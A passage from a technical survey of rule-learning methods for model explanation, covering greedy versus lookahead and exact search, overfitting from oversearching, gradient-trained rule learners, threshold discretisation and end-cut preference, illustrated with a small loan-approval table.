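|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | holds | x₁ comes in alone, then x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | holds | the last product adds only x₃ |
| x₁x₂ | fails | the only product brings in two features at once |

If the property fails, a greedy tree needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with d. If it holds, CART needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of d, unless some terms cancel. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, for example, setting x₁ to −1 leaves −1 + x₂x₃, which is exclusive-or again. Exact cancellations should be rare. Weak effects are a more realistic problem. For αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with a small α, a greedy tree needs at least on the order of 1/α² cases, which is roughly 10,000 when α is 0.01.

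The result is fairly encouraging for rule explanations, because a model that is a single conjunctive rule always has the property. Each of its conditions has some effect alone, but the effect shrinks as the rule gets longer. For a rule of s conditions, the squared correlation between one condition and the outcome is 1/(2^s − 1), which is 1/3 for two conditions and 1/63 for six. Ignoring smaller factors, CART needs about 4^s cases to learn such a rule, and an exhaustive search needs about 2^s. For six conditions, that is about 4,096 cases for CART and 64 for the exhaustive search.

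### Looking further ahead

Lookahead addresses this by scoring combinations of conditions before committing to the first one. In the loan example, scoring pairs finds "job = salaried and term = long", which has a precision of 100 percent. But with 25 features and 20 possible conditions for each, a learner has to score 120,000 pairs of conditions on different features, compared with 500 single conditions.

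Pairs also fail if the outcome depends on whether an odd number of three statements are true, because every pair then has a precision of 50 percent. The learner would have to score 18.4 million triples. *Better Short than Greedy* (Boley, Teshuva and colleagues, 2021) extends this pattern, called parity, to any number of numeric features with noise. Any group of features that leaves out at least one of them is unrelated to the outcome, so a learner that looks ahead k steps will miss a parity of k + 1 features.

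Beam search costs less but relies partly on luck. In the example with 100 features, all the single conditions are equally useless on average, so their ranking is random. If the beam holds 15 conditions on 15 different features, as a beam of CN2's size could, there is about a 28 percent chance that job or term is among them. One is enough, because adding the other at the next step gives a perfect rule. That is a big improvement on the 2 percent chance of greedy search, but a beam would have to keep nearly every condition to be sure of success. (Exclusive-or is a popular test for methods meant to do better than greedy search, including MetaTree, a neural network trained to choose tree splits.)

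### Searching for the best rule exactly

An exact search is guaranteed to find the best-scoring rule without scoring every rule. Boley and colleagues built one for boosting, which combines the votes of several rules, as SLIPPER does. Exact methods also exist for whole trees, even when every observed value is a possible threshold.

For numeric outcomes, let r be the difference between a case's outcome and the model's current prediction, and let m be the number of cases that a rule covers. The score is

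(sum of r over the covered cases)² / ( n · (m + λ/2) )

where n is the number of training cases and λ is a constant that penalises large votes. A rule scores well if the current model errs in the same direction on most of the cases it covers.

The search, called branch and bound, adds conditions one at a time. Before it extends a partial rule, it calculates an upper bound on the score of every possible extension, and if the bound is no higher than the best score found so far, it skips all those extensions. The bound is the highest score of any subset of the cases the partial rule covers, whether or not further conditions could select that subset. Boley and colleagues proved that the search can find the highest-scoring subset quickly by sorting the covered cases and checking only groups taken from one end of the order.

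In the example of the four loan applicants, let yes be +1 and no be −1, with a starting prediction of 0 for everyone and λ = 0. "Job = salaried" covers one +1 and one −1, so it scores 0. The best subset of the applicants it covers is the approved one alone, so its bound is 1²/(4 · 1) = 0.25. Because of this bound, the search keeps the partial rule, adds "term = long", and reaches 0.25. A greedy learner has no such bound, so it would have no basis for continuing.

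Boley and colleagues compared exact and greedy boosting on 24 prediction problems, with models of up to ten rules. Exact search had the higher average score on held-out data for every problem, but the gains were mostly small. By the scores in their results table, the difference averaged 0.016 on scales where 1 is perfect, and exceeded 0.01 on 14 problems and 0.03 on four.

One of the larger gains was on tic-tac-toe, where the task is to tell from a finished board whether x has won. Exact search raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.80. Exact and greedy search both began with the rule that x holds the middle square. Exact search then added winning lines, such as x in all three squares of the top row, while greedy search next added "bottom right is x and the middle is blank", which helped very little. This difference probably matters more for explanation than the score does, because a winning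 line is the reason x won.

The extra computing time was usually tolerable. Exact search took less than five times as long as greedy search on 13 problems. On the slowest problem, a set of employee records with 32 features, exact search took about 99 minutes and greedy search took 44 seconds. Exact search took less than an hour on every other problem.

### When a wider search overfits

The more rules a search considers, the more likely it is to find one that looks good by chance. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, called this problem oversearching. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, trace oversearching to the same cause as overfitting and choosing the wrong features. In each case, a learner compares many candidates and takes the one with the highest score without adjusting for how many it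 compared.

Suppose half the cases are positive and no feature is related to the outcome. A rule that covers ten cases has a 1 in 1,024 chance of covering only positives. If a learner tries 500 such rules with independent results, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one looks perfect. If it tries 120,000, about 117 will.

Jensen and Cohen discuss several corrections, including cross-validation and randomisation tests, which check how high the best score gets when there is no real pattern. The simplest is the Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of candidates. To keep the risk of any false discovery below 5 percent in this example, a perfect-looking rule has to cover at least 14 cases if it is the best of 500 candidates, and at least 22 if it is the best of 120,000. Needing eight more cases seems a small drawback of lookahead. With 1,000 applicants,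 each perfect loan rule would cover about 250 cases, well above either minimum. Jensen (1997), in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*, found that pruning with this adjustment led to better models, which supports the view that multiple comparisons are an important cause of overfitting.

Experiments on wider search have produced mixed results. Webb (1996) reports the result stated in the paper's title, *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*. But using all possible rules is different from finding the single best one, and Webb and three co-authors argue in *Better Short than Greedy* that boosting controls overfitting in a more principled way than a deliberately weak search does. Their results on held-out data support this for models of up to ten rules, though they acknowledge that the advantage of exact search tends to vanish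 in large models.

Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) re-examined oversearching and found that it depends on the score. More search improved performance with precision or the odds ratio but reduced it with more complex scores. Scores that worked well in greedy search usually gained nothing from a wider beam or an exhaustive search. They concluded that partial and finished rules need separate scores, an idea that Stecher and colleagues later tested. An experiment that widens the search but keeps a score tuned for greedy search can therefore underestimate how well wider search would perform with a different score.

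### Fitting all the conditions together

A learner can also start with provisional versions of all its conditions and adjust them together, instead of comparing separate rules. It does this by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, which changes each number in a model slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient descent can't adjust an ordinary threshold, because moving "income ≥ 38" to "income ≥ 38.1" changes no decision in the loan table of ten applicants, so the error stays the same.

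NeuRules, which Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), in *Neural Rule Lists*, introduced, solves this with soft conditions. A condition that requires a feature x to lie between a and b has a degree of truth

1 / ( 1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t) )

where t is called the temperature. "Income ≥ 38" has no upper bound, so the last term disappears. The table shows how true the condition is for two incomes on either side of the threshold.

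| Temperature | Income of 35 | Income of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At a high temperature, moving the threshold slightly changes how true the condition is for many cases, and the resulting change in error shows which way to move the threshold. As the temperature falls, the soft condition approaches a hard one. NeuRules keeps the temperature t at 0.2 for the first half of training and lowers it steadily to 0.05 in the second half, and the final rules use hard thresholds. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) also lowers a temperature during training and replaces the soft function with a hard step at the end. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which is about predicting the next event in a sequence, includes proofs that such soft functions converge to hard ones.

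NeuRules combines conditions by taking the weighted harmonic mean of their truth values. The mean is 1 when every condition is fully true and 0 when any condition with a positive weight is fully false. A weight of 0 removes a condition from the rule. But once a condition makes the mean 0, small changes to the weights leave it at 0, so training can't remove that condition. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small constant that keeps the mean slightly above 0. Training can then lower the weight of a condition that excludes a case the rule should cover. NeuRules also learns a priority for each rule, which sets its place in an ordered list.

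Gradient descent can learn exclusive-or if a rule starts with soft conditions on both relevant features. The adjustment to the job condition for each case then depends on how true the term condition is, so the interaction affects training from the start. But success is not guaranteed. Tan and colleagues describe research on neural networks in which one form of gradient training has the same staircase limit as greedy trees, while another learns exclusive-or from a number of cases roughly proportional to d.

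On 22 real datasets with two classes, and with ten rules allowed, NeuRules had an average F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines precision with the share of a class's cases that a model finds, and a perfect score is 1. The best competitor averaged 0.77, and the greedy learner RIPPER averaged 0.73. RIPPER scored only 0.03 on one dataset, and without that dataset it trails NeuRules by about 0.02. NeuRules did best relative to its rivals on Ring, which has only continuous features. It scored 0.92 there, and the next best method scored 0.83.

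Xu and colleagues also removed parts of NeuRules one at a time. Removing the small constant in the conjunction lowered average F1 by about 0.33, far more than any other change. Fixing the order of the rules lowered it by 0.05, and replacing the learned thresholds with evenly spaced ones lowered it by 0.04 or 0.05. For thresholds chosen by clustering, the paper reports a loss of 0.03 in one place and 0.14 in another. The 0.14 includes a drop from 0.93 to 0.33 on a dataset with no continuous features, so it can't be a fair measure of what learned thresholds contribute.

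Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) retested NeuRules on 42 datasets in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* and got a much less favourable result. On macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, NeuRules scored 65.8 out of 100, RIPPER 66.6 and a CART tree 73.5. Both papers promote their own method, and they use different datasets and measures, but together they give little reason to think that fitting conditions jointly beats greedy search on ordinary tables.

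Their own method, FLARE, scored 77.7, about the same as a random forest. It divides each numeric feature into overlapping ranges with labels such as "young" and "middle-aged". Where two neighbouring ranges overlap, the truth of one falls from 1 to 0 as the other's rises from 0 to 1, and training moves these boundaries. A rule's truth is the product of the truths of up to three conditions, and the rule adds that share of its points to each class's score. Unlike NeuRules, FLARE keeps its thresholds soft in the finished model, but it makes a definite choice of feature and range for each condition. Throughout training, it also predicts with one definite choice per condition, but it calculates the adjustments as if each condition were a mixture of the alternatives, so other features can still replace the chosen one.

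When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez instead trained two versions of FLARE as fully soft models and picked the definite conditions only at the end, macro-F1 fell by about 8 points, because the model they trained differed too much from the one they used. FLARE still can't improve a rule using a case that makes two of its conditions false. Training adjusts each condition in proportion to the truth of the rule's other conditions, so such a case leaves the whole rule unchanged. If this happens on every training case, FLARE restarts the rule at random.

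The most surprising ablation result is that the conditions themselves matter little for accuracy. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez grew 30 random trees, treated their leaves as rules, and learned only how much weight to give each one. This scored 72.2, while the four published gradient-trained rule learners in the same experiment scored between 57.9 and 67.0. Within a single FLARE model, searching for conditions added 2.4 points over leaving them random. Interactions added even less. Adding 20 searched two-condition rules to a model that already had every possible one-condition rule raised the score by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Search helped far more when there were thousands of features. In one setup, it raised accuracy from 45.0 to 70.6 percent on a network of scientific papers described by the words they contain.

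The full FLARE model is also hard to read because it averages eight models of 120 rules each. A smaller version with about 33 rules scored 74.0, barely above the CART tree.

A model can also predict accurately with the wrong rules. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez built four artificial tasks in which each class was a known conjunction over ten concepts. A version of FLARE reached a perfect score whether it searched for its conditions or kept random ones. However, its rules included an exact match for 90 percent of the true conjunctions when it searched, and for only 42 percent when it kept random conditions.

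## Turning a numeric feature into candidate thresholds

No applicant in the loan table has an income of 38 or a debt of 40. Both thresholds in the rule "debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38" are midpoints: 38 lies halfway between the incomes 35 and 41, and 40 halfway between the debts 35 and 45. A numeric feature allows infinitely many thresholds, so a method that scores conditions one by one first needs a finite list of candidate values. Researchers call the making of this list discretisation. It matters for every later step, because even an exact search can't choose a threshold that is missing from the list. (Methods that learn soft thresholds by gradient descent don't need a list, since training moves each threshold directly.)

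### Cuts that ignore the outcome

The most complete list contains every midpoint between neighbouring observed values. For the ten incomes, the midpoints are 25, 31.5, 38, 42.5, 48, 55, 60.5, 66.5 and 77.5. Any other threshold either divides the ten applicants in the same way as one of these or doesn't divide them at all, so adding it would not give a new split of the training cases.

A greedy learner can usually score every midpoint, because it sorts the cases once and then updates the counts on each side as it moves through them in order. A search over combinations of thresholds is harder because there are many more candidates. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) uses a dataset of 13,611 dry beans with 16 measurements each, which has 211,343 possible thresholds and therefore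 about 22 billion pairs of thresholds. With ten thresholds per measurement, there are only 12,720 pairs. A neural network that gives every candidate its own score also needs a short list.

The simplest short list is a set of evenly spaced values. Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference*, use one for DT-GFN, a neural network trained to sample decision trees. They rescale each feature to the range 0 to 1, space the thresholds evenly across it, and rule out any that would leave one side of a split empty.

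Four evenly spaced cuts on the loan incomes, including both ends, are 22, 43, 64 and 85. None of them separates 35 from 41. The nearest useful condition is "income ≥ 43", which excludes applicant 4, whom the model approved. Together with "debt ≤ 40", it gives a rule with perfect precision that covers only three of the four approvals. A finer grid doesn't reliably help. Five cuts include 37.75, which separates 35 from 41, but none of the cuts in a grid of six or seven does. An extreme value can also make most of the cuts useless. If applicant 10 earned 850 instead of 85, the four cuts would be 22, 298, 574 and 850, and the other nine applicants would all fall between the first two.

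Quantiles divide the sorted cases into groups of equal size, so they adapt to where the cases are, and an extreme value has little effect. By the usual method of interpolation, the quartiles of income are 36.5, 48 and 61.75, and the lower quartile separates 35 from 41. The upper quartile of debt is 48.75, and the rule "debt ≤ 48.75 and income ≥ 36.5" covers exactly the four approved applicants. This is partly luck, because using only the median income, 48, would also have missed the gap between 35 and 41. Quartiles are a common default. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies how explanations can help an attacker copy a model, notes that LIME, a popular tool for explaining single predictions, uses them unless the user chooses otherwise.

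Evenly spaced cuts and quantiles ignore the outcomes, so they often split a cluster of cases from the same class, as *Adaptive MSD-Splitting* (2026) describes. For example, the four approved applicants have debts of 20, 25, 30 and 35, with no other applicants in between. The lower quartile of debt, 21.25, and the median, 32.5, both split this group.

### Cuts chosen with the labels

A method that uses the outcomes can place its cuts where the outcome changes. Fayyad and Irani (1992), in *On the Handling of Continuous-Valued Attributes in Decision Tree Generation*, showed that the cut with the best entropy always lies between neighbouring cases of different classes. In the loan table, two of the nine midpoints for debt (17.5 and 40) and six of the nine for income meet this condition.

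The method also has to decide how many cuts to keep. Fayyad and Irani (1993) derived a test from the minimum description length principle, which accepts a cut only if it saves more bits in describing the outcomes than it takes to describe the cut. Suppose M cases have entropy H, and a cut divides them into M_L cases on the left with entropy H_L and M_R cases on the right with entropy H_R. The gain is the average number of bits saved per case:

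Gain = H − (M_L/M) · H_L − (M_R/M) · H_R

Let K, K_L and K_R be the numbers of classes that occur among all the cases, on the left and on the right. The method accepts the cut if

Gain > ( log₂(M − 1) + Δ ) / M

Δ = log₂(3^K − 2) − ( K · H − K_L · H_L − K_R · H_R )

The term log₂(M − 1) is the number of bits needed to specify which of the M − 1 possible places the cut is in. Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the classes on the two sides. Each class can occur on the left, on the right or on both sides, which makes 3^K combinations, but two of these are impossible because they would leave one side empty. If the method accepts a cut, it tests each side for further cuts in the same way.

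The best income cut for the ten applicants is 38. The three applicants below it were all declined, so H_L is 0. Four of the seven above it were approved, so H_R is 0.985. The entropy of the whole group is 0.971, so the gain is 0.971 − 0.7 × 0.985 = 0.28. The required gain is (3.17 + 2.84)/10 = 0.60, so the test rejects the cut. If there were 30 applicants, with each of these ten cases appearing three times, the gain would still be 0.28, but the required gain would fall to 0.26 and the test would accept the cut.

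The cut at 38, which failed the test on the whole table, passes if the method first chooses "debt ≤ 40". Six applicants then remain, and the cut separates them perfectly, with two refusals below it and four approvals above. The gain is now 0.92, which exceeds the required (2.32 + 0.97)/6 = 0.55.

*Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026), which learns rules about models of chemical reactions, recomputes the test in this way on the cases that the partial rule covers. It also keeps the best initial cut on a feature even if that cut fails the test. This seems sensible, because otherwise a small dataset could leave a useful feature with no candidates.

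Other methods use the labels differently. ChiMerge (Kerber, 1992) starts with every value in its own interval and merges neighbouring intervals whose class mixes are statistically similar. LIME can fit a small decision tree to each feature alone and use the tree's split points as thresholds.

All these methods evaluate one feature at a time, so they can't detect exclusive-or patterns. If a rule builder used one of them to fix its candidate thresholds before the search began, it could discard the thresholds needed to express such a pattern, and looking further ahead during the search would not recover them.

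Thresholds taken from a tree ensemble can avoid this problem, because the ensemble chooses many of them after splitting on other features. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) train a boosted ensemble, collect every threshold in its trees, and treat each one as a yes-or-no feature. They then repeatedly remove the least important feature and refit the ensemble, until they reach a preset limit. The remaining thresholds are enough to build a model about as accurate as the ensemble, and they prove a bound on how far the best single tree built from these thresholds can fall short. If the ensemble were just the three-leaf loan tree, it would supply two thresholds, debt at 40 and income at 38.

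Language models have become another source of candidate thresholds. *BoolXLLM* (2026) gives a language model each feature's name, description and units, along with the outcome to predict, and asks for sensible thresholds. The aim is to get conditions such as "age > 35" instead of "age > 36.33". Rounding a threshold doesn't change how it splits the training cases if the round number stays in the same gap between neighbouring values, as "income ≥ 40" does in the loan table. But the model proposes thresholds from descriptions, not from the cases, so they may fall outside that gap.

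### Fixed and recomputed lists

Some methods make the list once, before building any rule, and others make a new one from the cases that the partial rule covers.

| Source of cuts | Uses outcomes | Usually | Income cuts for the loan table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every midpoint | no | recomputed | 25, 31.5, 38, 42.5, 48, 55, 60.5, 66.5, 77.5 |
| Evenly spaced values | no | fixed | 22, 43, 64, 85 |
| Quartiles | no | fixed | 36.5, 48, 61.75 |
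| Entropy with the description-length test | yes | either | none at first; 38 after "debt ≤ 40" |
| Tree ensemble | yes | fixed | wherever the trees split income |

A method can also recompute any of the label-free lists, as PRIM does with quantiles. Recomputing would add the threshold the rule needs, 38, even to the evenly spaced cuts. After "debt ≤ 40", the highest remaining income is 70, so the four cuts become 22, 38, 54 and 70.

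A recomputed list can capture patterns that appear only in part of the data. But it can also give each rule its own thresholds, so a reader may see "income ≥ 38" in one rule and "income ≥ 41.5" in the next and be unable to tell whether the difference matters. A fixed list keeps the rules comparable. It also limits the number of candidates, which lowers the risk that one of them looks good by chance.

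### What coarse cuts cost

Brita and colleagues measured how much a short list of thresholds reduces accuracy. Their algorithm, ConTree, finds the tree with the fewest training errors for a given depth while considering every midpoint, which is possible because neighbouring thresholds give similar trees. Suppose the best tree so far makes 20 errors, and the best tree that starts by splitting income at some threshold makes 50. Moving that threshold past one applicant can reduce the errors by at most one, so ConTree skips every threshold within 30 applicants because none can beat 20. The most effective of its three skipping rules avoids 99.6 percent of the evaluations on average for trees of depth two.

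Brita and colleagues compared ConTree with optimal trees built from two shorter lists: thresholds at ten quantiles per feature, and thresholds guessed with McTavish and colleagues' method. They also included CART, which is greedy but can use any threshold. All the trees had a maximum depth of three, so a path had at most three conditions. They tested each method on held-out data from 16 datasets, with five random splits of each. The table gives the accuracy in percent for five of the datasets and the average over all 16.

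| Dataset | Optimal, all thresholds | Optimal, ten quantiles | Optimal, guessed thresholds | Greedy CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean | 86.8 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
| Segment | 87.1 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 56.8 |
| Page | 96.3 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Raisin | 85.2 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Rice | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Average of 16 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 83.6 |
| Best or tied for best | 12 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

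(The wins add up to 19 because ties count for every method involved.)

ConTree's advantage over the short lists of thresholds is statistically significant but small, and at least one of them matched or beat it on six datasets. Guessed thresholds were slightly better than ConTree on Eeg, Magic and Rice and tied with it on Htru. Ten quantiles were better on Raisin, and both lists tied with ConTree on Bidding. None of these leads exceeded half a percentage point.

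The number of thresholds doesn't explain the losses. On Bean, the guessed list was longer than the quantile list, with 194 thresholds against 160, but its tree was 4.7 points less accurate. Bean and Segment account for most of the shortfall of guessed thresholds. On the other 14 datasets, guessed thresholds trailed the full list by an average of about 0.3 points.

The search method mattered more than the number of candidate thresholds. Optimal trees limited to ten quantiles beat CART by 3.9 points on average, or by 2.3 without Segment, where CART did exceptionally badly. But CART won on Occupancy, Page, Rice and Skin, so a good search doesn't always make up for a missing threshold.

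Searching the full list also takes longer. ConTree took about a minute to find the best depth-three tree for Bean and had not finished the depth-four tree after four hours. For a rule of three conditions on an ordinary table, ten quantiles per feature look like a reasonable compromise. But a loss of less than a point in accuracy can still matter for an explanation. "Income ≥ 43" and "income ≥ 38" give different results for only one of the ten loan applicants, but that applicant would get a wrong account of the model's decision.

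### Whether quantiles are a poor choice

Two groups of researchers prefer other thresholds to quantiles, but they offer little evidence. Mahfoud and colleagues use evenly spaced thresholds in DT-GFN because they found that thresholds at quantiles "often overfit the train set", but they give no figures. Their claim is plausible for small datasets, because quantiles put many thresholds where the cases are crowded, and a tree can fit noise at each one. Evenly spaced thresholds on a skewed feature leave most cases in a few intervals, so a tree has fewer ways to separate them. But the ConTree results don't suggest that more thresholds generally cause overfitting, since the full list had far more than the quantile list and did better on held-out data.

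In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) prefer thresholds chosen using the labels. They explain a trained control program by describing when it takes each action, in terms such as "speed is low and angle is high". To decide where "low" ends, they fit a small decision tree to each feature separately, with the program's actions as the labels. The splits are based on Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random from the same group have different labels. They compared this method with splitting at the median by turning the explanations into rules and measuring how often the rules gave the same action as the program.

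| Task | Gini-based cut | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 49.0% | 33.8% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 81.8% | 68.3% |
| Tilting mobile-phone antennas | 78.2% | 67.1% |

The Gini-based cuts gave more faithful rules on all four tasks. Terra and colleagues suggest this is because the median can fall where the cases are crowded and so separate many similar cases. They conclude that Gini-based cuts are more faithful than "statistical quantiles", but the only quantile they tested was the median, with one cut per feature. A badly placed cut does far more damage when it is a feature's only cut than when it is one of ten. They also found that accuracy with Gini-based cuts rose from 74.7 to 80.2 percent when they allowed five levels per feature instead of two, so some of the median's disadvantage might disappear with more cuts.

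The two findings don't make a case against quantiles, because they disagree on whether cuts should use the labels, and neither includes published figures comparing several quantiles with the same number of other cuts. When a method can use only one or two cuts per feature, the results of Terra and colleagues are a good reason to choose them with the labels. With ten cuts, the ConTree comparison is the better guide, and there quantiles, which ignore the labels, did slightly better on average than thresholds from an ensemble.

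### Why weak signals push thresholds to the edge

A long list of thresholds causes another problem when a feature has little to do with the outcome. The best-scoring threshold then tends to lie near one end of the range, where it separates a handful of cases from the rest. Breiman and colleagues, who introduced CART in 1984, called this end-cut preference.

For a numeric outcome, CART scores a cut by how much it reduces the squared error. If k of the N cases fall on one side, the reduction is

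( k · (N − k) / N ) · (difference between the averages of the two sides)²

Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees*, explain that the average of a tiny group varies a lot, so noise alone can make it very different from the other side's average. That is only part of the reason, because the first factor in the formula compensates for group size. If the outcome is pure noise with variance σ², the expected squared difference is σ² · N / (k · (N − k)), so the expected score is σ² for every cut.

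The highest score tends to fall near the edges of the range because cuts there offer more separate chances of a high score. Moving a cut so that one side grows from 500 cases to 501 hardly changes either side's average, so the two scores are almost equal, but growing a side from one case to two can change its average a lot. Each doubling of the smaller side gives roughly one new chance. With 1,000 cases, the smaller side can double about nine times between 1 and 500, but fewer than three of those doublings happen in the middle 80 percent of the range.

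In *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART*, Xu, Cai and Tan (2026) restate the classical result that if the outcome is pure noise, the chance that one side of the cut holds less than any fixed fraction of the cases, however small, approaches 1 as the data grow. They also quote a more precise result from Cattaneo and colleagues. With n cases and any a and b between 0 and 1, where a is below b, the chance that the group at a given end has between n^a and n^b cases is at least (b − a)/(2e) in the limit. For a million cases, counting both ends, this suggests at least an 18 percent chance that one side has fewer than 1,000.

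Rule learners that use FOIL's gain should have less of this problem, because the gain tends to be higher for conditions that keep many positives. Suppose half of 1,000 cases are positive and the feature is irrelevant. A condition that keeps only one case, a positive, gains 1 bit, while one that by chance keeps 258 positives among 500 cases gains about 12 bits. The learner may still choose a useless threshold, but probably not one at the edge.

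### How inaccurate the small groups can be

In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026) analyzed how edge cuts affect estimates for individuals. A causal tree divides people into groups and estimates a treatment's effect in each group. Their theorem assumes nearly ideal conditions: random assignment to treatment, an effect that is the same for everyone, independent continuous features and noise without extreme outliers. The tree splits greedily and may make any split that leaves enough cases on both sides to calculate the split's score.

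For any b between 0 and 1 and large enough n, the tree's worst error anywhere is at least C · n^(−b/2) with probability above c · b, where C and c are positive constants that don't depend on n. This is because an edge cut can produce a group of about n^b people, whose average has a random error of about n^(−b/2). With a million people and b = 0.2, the group has about 16 members. Ignoring constants, its error is about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, compared with a thousandth for an average over everyone. Since b can be as small as we like, the worst error isn't guaranteed to shrink as fast as n^(−a) for any fixed a > 0.

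A common safeguard, called honesty, uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that it barely helps here, because the group is still tiny whichever part is used to compute its average. Honesty only removes a factor of √(log log n) from the lower bound on the error, and that factor is about 1.6 for a million cases.

They also prove that the average squared error over the whole population is small under the same conditions. For a tree of fixed depth, this error shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, because few people belong to the badly estimated groups. A good average score can therefore hide bad estimates for some people. This is a particular problem for local explanations, since the person asking for one may be in a badly estimated group.

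The theorem doesn't directly cover the treatment-effect rules in Wu and colleagues' DISCRET, because a trained network chooses the conditions in those rules. But DISCRET also has little protection against tiny groups, since it only avoids empty ones.

### Better stopping and more balanced splits

Xu, Cai and Tan show that the end-cut preference seen with pure noise also occurs when a real pattern exists but is too weak to stand out from the noise in the group the tree is splitting.

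A cut near the edge of a group's range doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Suppose the outcome is flat over the lower half of a feature's range and rises steadily over the upper half. If a group contains the flat half and a thin slice of the rising half, the best cut lies close to that slice and leaves very few cases on one side. This cut follows a real change in the outcome, and a rule banning unbalanced splits would prevent the tree from finding it.

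They therefore recommend controlling when the tree stops, preferably by leaving a group unsplit when its best cut would reduce the squared error, divided by n, by less than a set amount. If that amount is a suitable multiple of (log n)/n, the tree stops before noise determines its cuts, and they prove that its error is then close to the best possible at every point simultaneously. The proof assumes that some single cut always removes a fixed share of the variation in a group, so it does not cover exclusive-or. Fayyad and Irani's test works in much the same way, since the gain it requires also shrinks roughly as (log M)/M.

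A minimum group size is the more familiar safeguard, but a single minimum suits some regions better than others. Xu, Cai and Tan simulated 3,000 cases with an outcome that was jagged over half the range and straight over the other half. The best minimum size was about 45 at a point in the jagged half and between 105 and 135 at a point in the straight half. A single limit on the error reduction worked well at both points.

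Zhang and Luo change the score instead. CART minimises the sum of the squared errors on the two sides, while their minimax split minimises the larger of the two. A cut near the edge leaves nearly all the error on one side, so it scores badly. As a threshold moves up, the error below it can only grow and the error above it can only shrink. With a continuous feature, the best minimax cut lies where the two errors are equal, and each side then has at most half the original error. They tested it on a wave with two full cycles, using 100 noisy training points at a time. The average test error was 0.19 for the minimax tree and about 0.34 for CART at depth four, and 0.20 and 0.40 at depth five.

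The loan table shows a drawback of minimax for rule explanations. If we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, cutting income at 38 leaves a squared error of 0 below and 1.71 above, the lowest sum of any cut. Cutting at 48 leaves 0.8 below and 1.2 above. CART would choose 38, while minimax would choose 48, and the cut at 48 puts applicant 4 on the wrong side. A conjunctive rule needs only one good side, but under minimax a perfect side doesn't make up for a mixed one.

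Edge cuts may even be useful in random forests. Zhang and Luo cite an argument by Ishwaran (2015) that an edge cut on an irrelevant feature wastes few cases, because the large side keeps almost all of them for later splits. If a rule continues with the large side, the extra condition is almost harmless, although a reader may mistake it for a real reason. Continuing with the small side leaves the rule with only a few cases. In methods where the case being explained determines the operator, people with unusually high or low values are most likely to get such a rule.

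## Choosing the operator and the category value

A threshold splits the cases into two groups, and the operator determines which group the rule keeps. A learner that looks for rules about a whole model or dataset has to try both directions for a numeric feature and every category for a categorical one. Cohen and Singer's SLIPPER tests ≤ and ≥ with every observed value of a numeric feature, and equality with every category. On the loan table, that gives 20 conditions for income, 20 for debt and 2 for job.

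A local rule must also be true of the case it explains. "If debt > 40 then no" has perfect precision on the loan table, but it can't explain the decision about applicant 4, whose debt is 20. Some methods for local rules therefore use the case's own values to set the operator and the category.

### Letting the case decide

In DISCRET, once the network has picked a feature and a threshold, Wu and colleagues use ≥ if the case's value is above the threshold and ≤ otherwise. For a categorical feature, the condition always requires the case's own category. In one of their examples, the rule for a premature infant includes a weight of at most 1.5 and a mother aged at most 19, because the infant's values lie at or below both thresholds.

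Each condition is then true of the case, so the finished rule always covers the case, however poorly the network chooses. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of an Anchors explanation, which admits only rules that the case satisfies. Each condition in such a rule fixes one feature at the case's own value.

Fixing the operator also reduces the number of possible rules. With 25 features, 10 thresholds per feature and two operators, there are about 11.3 trillion rules with six conditions on different features. Halving the options for each condition divides that total by 2⁶, or 64, leaving about 177 billion. If a method divides every feature into ranges and allows only the range that contains the case, there is only one possible condition per feature, and 177,100 rules remain.

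The guarantee is only that the rule applies to the case, so the rule may still be imprecise. Two similar cases can get opposite conditions from the same threshold. With a threshold of 43, applicant 4 (income 41) gets "income ≤ 43" and applicant 5 (income 44) gets "income ≥ 43".

### When the operator points the wrong way

Suppose the only income thresholds are the four evenly spaced cuts at 22, 43, 64 and 85. The model approved applicant 4, and the rule that describes the model's approvals needs a lower bound on income above 35 and no higher than 41. None of the four cuts is in that range. The table shows the result of adding each cut to the partial rule "debt ≤ 40".

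| Cut | Condition that is true of applicant 4 | Applicants covered | Precision for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | income ≥ 22 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 4/6 |
| 43 | income ≤ 43 | 1, 3, 4 | 1/3 |
| 64 | income ≤ 64 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3/5 |
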